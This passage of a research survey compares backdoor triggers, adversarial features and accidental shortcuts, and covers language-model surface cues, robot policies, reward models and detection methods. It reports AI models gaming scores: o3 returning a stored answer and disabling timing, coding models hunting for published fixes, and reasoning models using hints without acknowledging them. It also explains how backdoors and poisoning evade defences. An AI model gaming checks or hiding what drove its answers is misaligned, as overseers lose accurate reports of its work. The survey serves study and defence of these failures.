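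In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained with a trigger in 1.5% of its training images got 86.6% of ordinary test images right, but only 19.9% when the researchers added the trigger to them.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the trigger as an extra feature, f_adv, that the attacker adds to the input features. The tampering creates a correlation between the trigger and the target, c(f_adv, f_target), that does not exist in the ground-truth distribution. The trigger is also irrelevant to the task, so a model that relies on it uses a shortcut under the survey's definition.

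The strength of a spurious correlation is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In another of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images were given a red square and the same label. The correlation between the square and that label is only about 0.29, because most images with the label have no square, whereas the correlation between background and bird type in Waterbirds is 0.87. But every training image with the square has that label, while some Waterbirds images show landbirds on water.

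### Is a backdoor a shortcut with an author?

A typical backdoor trigger counts as a spurious feature even under Tanaka and colleagues' definition, which excluded the Waterbirds background. The definition requires a feature to add information about the label in training but not in deployment. Once an attacker has added the trigger to some horse images and labelled them "dog", the animal no longer determines the label, so the trigger adds information. In deployment, the trigger has no bearing on the correct label.

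Models also seem to learn triggers much as they learn other easy cues. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, found that the loss on poisoned examples usually falls faster than the loss on clean ones. The difference was larger with more poisoned examples or a stronger trigger, as one would expect from Hermann and colleagues' work on availability.

A backdoor can be treated as a spurious feature even though it is intentional, because a careless collector could produce the same images and labels as an attacker. Intent matters a great deal after training, though. An attacker can use the trigger whenever an error would be most useful, whereas hospitals don't move their metal tokens to fool a network. The trigger's frequency in past data is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

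Accidental cues can be more common than backdoor triggers. Water is behind most waterbirds, for example, while a trigger may be in only 1% of the training images. But networks can also learn very rare accidental cues. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few correctly labelled images of one class, in datasets of at least 50,000 images. They then counted the test images for which the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points. With some patterns, one to three training examples were enough to increase this count significantly. This effect is weaker than a working backdoor, because a higher probability does not always change the model's answer. The paper also cites a real case in which one training photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background made a classifier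 more likely to answer "Tony Blair" for any picture with a pink background.

The clearest difference between a backdoored network and one that relies on the background is how each behaves without its cue. A network that classifies birds by the water behind them makes mistakes on ordinary photographs of birds, while a backdoored network uses the animal itself whenever the trigger is absent. The backdoored network's score on clean test images is therefore good evidence that it can recognise animals, so this is not Clever Hans behaviour, even though the network has a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy would expose the backdoor only if the test set already included images with the trigger.

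### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. To show this, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the classifier more likely to predict "cat". An ordinary dataset could plausibly include cats in hats, so the data alone doesn't show whether the hats are an attack.

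They also point out that an attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". The tennis ball and antlers are less convincing as spurious features, because a picture with an added tennis ball does contain one, and antlers are good evidence of a deer. These examples show that an attacker can manipulate a model through core features too.

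Every defence therefore depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each common one can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows this can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | Hats do not fit the expected form |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones | Correctly labelled poisoned examples can help |
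| Common natural features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output for the labelled class on examples with a given feature, when k of the training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful trigger has no effect when no training example contains it and a large effect when enough do, so its strength must be high at some number of examples in between. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of each dataset to estimate which examples shared the strongest feature, then removed the most suspicious examples and retrained.

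Across eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older defence did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71% accuracy on images with the trigger against one of the other two.

The assumption initially failed for one attack, which had poisoned 5% of the images. Half the dataset still contained so many triggered images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller random parts solved the problem, but the researchers had found the problem by checking against the known poisoned images, which a real defender could not do. A legitimate feature can also be very strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which one more training picture may help a lot. Clean datasets have a strongest feature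 too, so finding one does not prove that anyone attacked the dataset.

#### Two kinds of "natural backdoor"

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for everyday objects in existing datasets that could serve as triggers. They found many, including jeans, chain-link fences and doormats. But these objects became triggers only after the researchers had relabelled the pictures that contained them. For models trained on data from Open Images, a large public collection, the average results were:

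| Training labels | Accuracy on pictures without the object | Pictures with the object that got the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 0% |
| Changed for pictures with the object | 72% | 68% |

The objects occurred naturally, but the attacker created their correlation with the wrong label. Four existing defences failed against these triggers. One detected about 65% of the poisoned images, but removing those images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

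Other researchers use "natural backdoor" for a trigger that already works on a model nobody has attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor, including a small patch that controlled a normally trained image classifier. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found natural backdoors in language models that analyse computer code. Some words correlated strongly with a label in clean but biased training data, and these words could then trigger that label. The second paper is better evidence that a backdoor can arise without an attacker, because both the words and their correlation with the label were already in the training data.

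### Adversarial examples and non-robust features

Many researchers used to see adversarial examples as a sign of defects in the model, such as overfitting. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they can also come from features that really do predict the label. For a task with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f *useful* if it is correlated with the label:

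E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. The feature is *robustly useful* if it stays correlated after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature f and the label y are each 1 or −1 and match 90% of the time, so the average of y · f(x) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an adversary can always flip f with a change too small for people to notice, they can make the average −1. The feature is then useful but *non-robust*.

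To test whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training images and chose a new, wrong class for each. They altered each image very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier gave the wrong class, and used that class as the new label. To a person, the result was a set of normal pictures with incorrect labels. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set:

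| How the researchers chose the wrong labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No wrong labels (ordinary training) | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule, with one wrong class for each true class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test because it consistently pairs what a person can see in a picture with the wrong label, so a network that learned only the visible features would get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come largely from something in the tiny alterations that also helps to classify untouched photographs.

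#### Are these features spurious?

Non-robust features work on ordinary test data, so they are not spurious if the model only has to handle more data from the same source. But they are spurious under Bell and Wang's human-likeness frame, because people cannot see them. They may still be worth using, like the imagined lung pattern that no radiologist could see.

If an attacker can flip a feature at will, it no longer predicts the label in deployment, and relying on it becomes a shortcut under both Geirhos and colleagues' and Tanaka and colleagues' definitions. The same feature can therefore be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs but spurious in one that controls access to a building. Ilyas and colleagues come close to this view when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since people choose which changes should not matter.

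#### What the replies found

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises six replies published in the online journal Distill. Two respondents independently repeated the mislabelling experiment, and nobody reported a failed replication. One reply treated non-robust features as a special case of the familiar problem of models relying on superficial correlations. Another found that robust networks are better at transferring artistic styles between pictures, which is less relevant to whether the features are spurious.

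Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He constructed alterations that fooled one network 98.6% of the time but had the same effect on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment, networks trained on the standard alterations got 23.7% of the original test images right, while those trained on his alterations got 2.5% right. He also objected that every dataset has non-robust features under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, so we learn nothing about a particular dataset by applying it.

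Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that the alterations are not necessary. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace attributes this to the wrong labels leaking information about what the first network had learned.

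Gabriel Goh's reply *Robust Feature Leakage* considered whether the alterations might add some ordinary, visible features. This explained a little of the result when the labels were assigned at random, but Goh found no evidence of it when they were assigned by a fixed rule. In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), he described "contaminated" features, which are fragile only because a useful robust feature is mixed with a useless fragile one.

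The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They accepted Wallace's explanation in one sense, since they had also hypothesised that useful features were being passed on. They suggested that his first network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs and so labelled a horse on grass "frog". A new network could learn the same association, which would help it recognise real frogs. If so, some of what networks learn from apparently meaningless labels may be ordinary background shortcuts.

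The evidence still supports the narrower claim that at least some adversarial examples exploit features that predict the label. It is less clear how widely useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, and concludes that non-robust features do not meet this standard. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, separating examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one model.

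### Planted cues that protect people

Developers can mark a model as their own with the same mechanism that backdoors use. They train it to give secret answers to a few unusual inputs, and this *watermark* can later help show that someone has copied the model. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs, each with an answer chosen at random from ten classes. An unrelated model would match about two of the answers by chance, so a model that matched all 20 would almost certainly be a copy.

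People who publish photographs can also plant a cue to stop others from training useful models on them. They alter each image slightly so that its label is easy to predict from the alteration. A network trained on these images learns the alteration and does badly on unaltered photographs. Researchers call such data *unlearnable*, and *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) explains the effect as shortcut learning. Nakkiran pointed out a similar implication of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, that tiny changes to every training image, with all the labels still correct, could make a network give a particular wrong answer 43.7% of the time.

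| Planted cue | Training examples with the cue | Model's answers without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger | Few | Normal |
| Watermark | Few | Normal |
| Unlearnable data | All or nearly all | Poor |

Unlearnable data are closer to an ordinary shortcut than a backdoor is, because a model trained on them fails when the cue is missing. *Be Persistent* (2024) reports that unlearnable data and almost all the backdoor attacks it tested leave detectable traces in a network's structure, and raises the possibility that one method could counter both. Such a method would also remove the protection that unlearnable data give people's photographs.

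### Do defences carry over to accidental shortcuts?

Because the mechanisms are so similar, each field could plausibly use the other's methods. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* suggests that SCALE-UP, a backdoor detector that checks whether predictions stay consistent when the input values are scaled, could also find shortcuts. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, also propose exchanging methods between the two fields, but neither proposal comes with test results.

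The most direct test, *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found that methods for improving worst-group accuracy without group labels can also help poisoning attacks succeed. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives these more weight when training a second model. On Waterbirds with a planted backdoor, it selected 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, as it should, but also 98.5% of the poisoned images. In one case, giving poisoned examples more weight raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

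In Waterbirds, poisoning 1% of the training set affects about 48 images, and the set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. If an attacker labels a landbird on land "waterbird", a model that relies on the background makes what looks like the same error as on a real waterbird on land, because both images show land and are labelled "waterbird". Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no method based on the size of the loss can separate the poisoned images from the real waterbirds on land.

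Backdoor defences had the opposite problem. One defence that removes unusual training examples also removed members of the small groups. Worst-group accuracy was 41%, compared with 55% when the researchers kept those examples. Combining the two types of method did not solve the problem, because a defence strict enough to remove the poison also removed the examples that the other method needed.

These results seem to contradict *BackdoorBench*, which found that models learn poisoned examples quickly. The number of poisoned examples probably explains much of the difference, since *BackdoorBench* found faster learning when there were more of them, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues studied attacks with few. A defence that looks for examples learned early could therefore miss a small attack, while one that looks for difficult examples could miss a large one.

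Ideas from shortcut research have had more success against backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) used them to defend language models. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a separate branch to the network to absorb the poisoned examples early in training. An attack designed to keep the trigger out of this branch succeeded 0.01% of the time against the defence, and accuracy on clean images was 94.16%. The method might not work on Waterbirds, where 95% of the images support the background rule, because a branch that absorbed them all would leave little to learn from.

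Applying ideas from research on adversarial examples to spurious correlations looks more promising. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) extends learning from adversarial alterations to *counterfactual* images, which are altered just enough to change a classifier's answer while still looking realistic. It reports that training on these images reduces reliance on accidental cues, including the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

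## Language models and robots: shortcuts, reward hacking and leaked answers

Most of the models discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Ye and colleagues, for example, define a spurious correlation for a training set in which every example belongs to one of K classes. With a language model, the user instead states the task in a prompt, so a feature can be relevant for one prompt and irrelevant for the next. The length of a film review has little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, but it is a core feature if the user asks whether the review will fit on a page.

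The training data are also harder to check. Anyone can count the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds, but the text behind a large language model is far too long to read, and most developers keep it private. If a model gets a high score without the intended ability, there are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Where the cue is | A test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | The wording of the question or the answers | Keep the cue and change the fact that decides the answer |
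| Unmentioned hint | The prompt | Ask the same question without the hint |
| Answers seen in training | The training data | Ask new questions of the same kind |
| Reward hacking | The scoring rule | Check the work in a way that the score does not |

### Surface cues

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly every time.

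They argue that even a correct answer is weak evidence, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry, so the better choice changes too. Let p₁ be how often a model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the hidden requirement applies, and p₂ how often it does so when the requirement is absent. Their measure, *selectivity*, is p₁ − p₂, so a model that always recommends driving gets 1 − 1 = 0.

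| Model | p₁ | p₂ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest p₁ of the ten models tested but only the fourth-highest selectivity. The human figure is slightly biased in people's favour, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Anthropic and DeepSeek have since released newer models, which may do better.

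The researchers also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with public weights. Every model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance would have made no difference if the models had based their answers on the need to bring the car. Six models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh correctly chose driving at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

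Distance is relevant to most questions about walking, so it is not a spurious feature in the usual sense. The models gave it too much weight, as the medical models did with age.

Grammar can be a cue as well. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, further trained OLMo-2 language models on facts from several subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly when the sentence had the usual pattern for its subject, but only 40% when it had another subject's pattern. Replacing key words with their opposites, which ruined the meaning, left accuracy at 93% as long as the pattern stayed the same. In one example, a model answered "France" to the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the largest model gave the expected answer to only 13% of such nonsense sentences in the main experiment.

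A benchmark can contain surface cues even if nobody has shown that a model uses them. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers. Six simple properties of the answer text, such as its length and the number of negations, predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.715. A model that had learned the same pattern could score above chance without knowing the facts.

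### Robots that follow the picture instead of the instruction

A cue can also replace the instruction itself. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied robot policies that take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. Their definition of a visual shortcut uses four variables:

- T is the task that the instruction names.
- U is the visual information that the robot needs, such as the position of a cup.
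- Z is an irrelevant visual cue, such as the background.
- A is the action.

In the training data, the cue carries information about the task (I(T; Z) > 0). The intended policy, π(A | U, T), chooses actions from the relevant visual information and the instruction. The shortcut policy, π(A | U, Z), uses the cue in place of the instruction. Unlike Tanaka and colleagues' definition, this one also covers a cue that matches the task in every training example.

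The test pairs each instruction with the other task's cue. If training contained only the instruction–cue pairs (T₁, Z₁) and (T₂, Z₂), the robot is tested on (T₁, Z₂) and (T₂, Z₁). The *shortcut rate* is the share of these trials in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training. In one simulated experiment, the robot had to pick up a bowl from one of two places, and each task had a different camera angle.

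The researchers' remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to predict the task from the image features during training. The part of the network that processes images learns to make this prediction harder, so its features become a less stable guide to the task than the instruction. The results before and after were:

| Model | Shortcut rate | Success on crossed trials | Success on familiar pairs |
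|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π₀ | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π₀.₅ | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials before the change, but it never attempted the task that matched the cue. A low score on shifted data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a particular shortcut. The models in the table had the same training examples but very different shortcut rates, so the data alone do not determine whether a model learns a shortcut.

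The remedy was least reliable for π₀.₅. It worked in two of three training runs, but in the third the robot still followed the cue about 90% of the time. The researchers used success on crossed trials to decide how strongly to apply the remedy to each model, so the reported improvements may be somewhat overstated.

They repeated the test with a physical robot that had learned to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left. The demonstrations with the purple cup also had a blue towel in the background. SmolVLA-V1 followed these cues in all 40 crossed trials. After task scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40. The effect is large, but it comes from only two tasks and one trained model per condition.

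### Hints that a model uses without saying so

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits improper cues that the models used.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

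Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted the hint as influential. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Hint acknowledged |
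|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and DeepSeek-R1's was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can make a large difference, because a model can mention a professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion decided the answer. For the professor hint, a second method that accepted any characteristic phrase, such as "the professor believes", gave a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%.

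People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers.

A model can be right to use a hint. An expert's opinion is often good evidence, and a user who supplies one may want the model to consider it. But if the question is meant to test the model's own knowledge, the hint is like the questioner's movement that Hans responded to. Whether the model mentions the hint is a separate matter, since a model could openly rely on a bad cue or leave out a good reason.

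### Answers seen in training

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The original human-written fixes are public, so they may be in the model's training data.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 repeatedly questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to do this.

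This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how much their scores depended on them. More direct evidence about this comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

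As the section on Clever Hans explained, answering from memory is overfitting rather than a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' scheme.

The benchmark's tests also had faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

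### Reward models that prefer longer answers

Faulty scoring does more damage when developers use it for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those with high rewards. For open-ended questions, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a separate network trained on people's choices between answers. If people tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

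Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models preferred correct answers to incorrect ones on school mathematics problems. The correct answer was either about as long as the incorrect one or more than twice as long. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was longer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

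Other evidence suggests that the remaining preference for length can be modest. *PIKA* (2025) had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. Some of this preference may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

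But a small preference in a reward model can have a large effect on the language model trained with it. Let r be the reward and π₀ the language model before training. With a common training objective, the best possible trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the longer one gets 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.02, the longer answer becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the shorter one. Real training may stop well before this point.

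An obvious correction is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues did this while training a small Llama model (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026). Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

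Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the average true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. Length is often not spurious by this definition, because it can indicate useful content that no other listed feature measures.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an example. METR asked the model o3 to write a fast program and compared the program's output with a stored correct answer. o3's program found the stored answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time.

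METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where the model could read the whole scoring program. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this.

Newer models still exploit flaws in task specifications. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some of which did not involve coding. They found that all the models did this, Grok 4 most often.

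*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested nine coding models on 20 difficult software problems. Gui had removed every copy of the solutions and blocked internet access, so the models could not find them. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still searched for a finished fix, and more models tended to search when the problem was harder. Claude Opus 4.8's only flagged action was a reasonable step for the problem it was working on. The study did not include OpenAI's models.

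### Is reward hacking a kind of shortcut learning?

Gui argues that the models were trained in environments where the answer was accidentally available, learned to look for it, and kept looking after it was gone. A classifier that learned to use a source tag on horse pictures would be in much the same position if someone cropped out the tags. Gui inferred this origin without access to the models' training. The behaviour might have another explanation, since a programmer who was stuck might also check for a newer version of the code.

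Lamparth and colleagues see a similar parallel with supervised learning in their length experiment. In both cases, when a developer suppresses one cue, training can shift to another cue correlated with it.

Reward hacking can count as a shortcut even if the model has the ability that the task is meant to test, because none of the four formal definitions of a shortcut requires the model to lack that ability. A backdoored network, for example, can recognise animals well and still follow the trigger when it is present. A reward hacker may likewise have the intended ability. METR contrasts o3 with an older program that played a boat-racing game and had no general knowledge of what its designers wanted. One of the models in Gui's study failed to find a finished fix and then worked one out from the code.

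The scoring rule is a better reason to keep the terms apart. Waterbirds has some labelling errors, but a rule that identified every bird correctly would still score higher than one that used only the background. Images of birds against the other type's usual background lower the background rule's score, so adding more of them would help. In METR's example, the program that returned the stored answer appeared faster than any program that computed the answer could be. More training with the same score would strengthen this behaviour, so the developer has to correct the score. The same is true of a hiring model whose training records contain unfair rejections.

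The preference for long answers shows how shortcut learning can lead to reward hacking. If a reward model learns to use length because it happened to correlate with quality in people's choices, it has learned a shortcut. A language model trained with that reward model then gets more reward for longer answers, whatever their quality. This is reward hacking, because the language model is responding correctly to a faulty reward.

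Leaked answers are harder to classify because the score may accurately reflect the result. If a model copies the official fix for a bug, the tests pass and the bug is gone, which is enough for a user who only wanted working software. But copying is a failure if the developer wanted to measure or train the ability to fix bugs, and the model will be of little use when a bug has no published fix.

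## Detection: how unwanted cues are found

Every method for finding an unwanted cue assumes something about how such cues behave. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* sorts the methods into four families, which differ mainly in this assumption:

| Assumption | What the method examines | A cue it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Networks learn unwanted cues early or easily | A network's outputs after little training | One that the network learns late |
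| Changing the cue changes the prediction | Predictions before and after a change to the input | One that nobody thinks of changing |
| Explanations reveal the cue | Heatmaps and other accounts of what drove an output | One with no distinct shape, such as blur |
| Someone knows the causal structure | Statistical patterns that follow from a causal graph | One that arises through a path missing from the graph |

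### Cues that a network learns early

SPARE, one of the methods in the survey, clusters a network's outputs for its training examples during the first few passes through the data. This can work on Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues' network still followed the background almost completely after one pass. Of the 1,113 training images labelled "waterbird", such a network would give high waterbird scores to most of the 1,057 with water and low scores to most of the 56 with land. A clustering algorithm could separate the two sets by score, without any record of the backgrounds.

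Related methods limit the network instead of the training time. One uses a small network that can learn only easy features. Another uses strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make the network depend more on the shortcut. This second method suits only data with at most one spurious attribute.

These methods produce sets of images without naming the cue. Someone who looked through the 56 pictures might notice the land in the background, but mislabelled or blurred pictures of waterbirds could end up in the same cluster. If every waterbird were on water, there would be no second cluster to find. An easy core feature can also cause a false alarm, because the network learns it early too.

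### Changing the cue

Covering Hans's eyes and cutting the source tag out of a horse picture both test whether changing the cue changes the answer. The change should not affect the correct answer or anything else that matters, which is often hard to arrange. For example, pasting a bird onto a new background can leave a visible outline, and a network might respond to the outline.

The *Rubber Ruler Test*, by Tanaka and colleagues, uses a change that provably leaves the correct answer alone. It applies to their models that predict how optimisation algorithms will perform. In the main experiment, the model predicted how likely one algorithm was to find a lower value than another, when both search only by comparing values. Let f be the function and g any strictly increasing transformation. For any two points a and b,

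g(f(a)) < g(f(b)) exactly when f(a) < f(b)

For example, if g turns the values 1, 4 and 100 into 1, 2 and 3, it changes the distances between them but keeps their order. Every comparison then has the same result, so an algorithm that starts from the same random seed visits the same points. The probability that one algorithm beats the other stays the same, so a model's prediction should also stay the same.

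The test has four steps:

1. Train the model on the original functions.
2. Stretch the values of each test function with a random increasing curve, as if measuring them with a rubber ruler.
3. Run the algorithms again on the stretched functions to obtain the correct answers.
4. Compare the model's R² on the original and stretched functions.

Tanaka and colleagues trained on 2,400 functions and tested on 240. The correct answer was identical before and after stretching for all 240, but the predictions were not:

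| Information given to the model | R² on original functions | R² on stretched functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 numerical summaries | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 summaries that stretching does not change | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first model also had those 36 summaries, but it relied so heavily on the other 23 that it was less accurate than a model without them. With four more sets of random curves, its R² was between −0.04 and 0.13. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

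A model without this shortcut can achieve an R² higher than 0.45. When the researchers replaced the values with their ranks before calculating the summaries, R² was 0.66 on both sets of functions.

The fall from 0.85 is better supported than the comparison with 0.45, which became inconclusive when the researchers allowed for chance in the selection of functions. The main result also comes from a single pair of algorithms. Stretching changes the performance of algorithms that use the values themselves, so for them a drop in R² might only mean that the model failed to predict this change.

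The survey notes that these methods usually need an expert to choose the change, because few tasks offer one that is provably irrelevant. For example, shortcut testing for fairness strengthens or weakens the encoding of an attribute, such as age, that someone has to name. Some methods choose the changes automatically. One removes bands of coarse or fine detail from images, one band at a time, and ranks the bands by how much the network's loss changes. This can identify the detail that a network depends on, but not whether the network should depend on it.

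### Searching for cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for possible cues and the test of whether a text classifier uses them. Their procedure is:

1. A language model reads small batches of training texts, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
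2. Another language model checks the code, and the first rewrites any faulty lines. The procedure then merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and do so again in a separate part.
4. A screening test asks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
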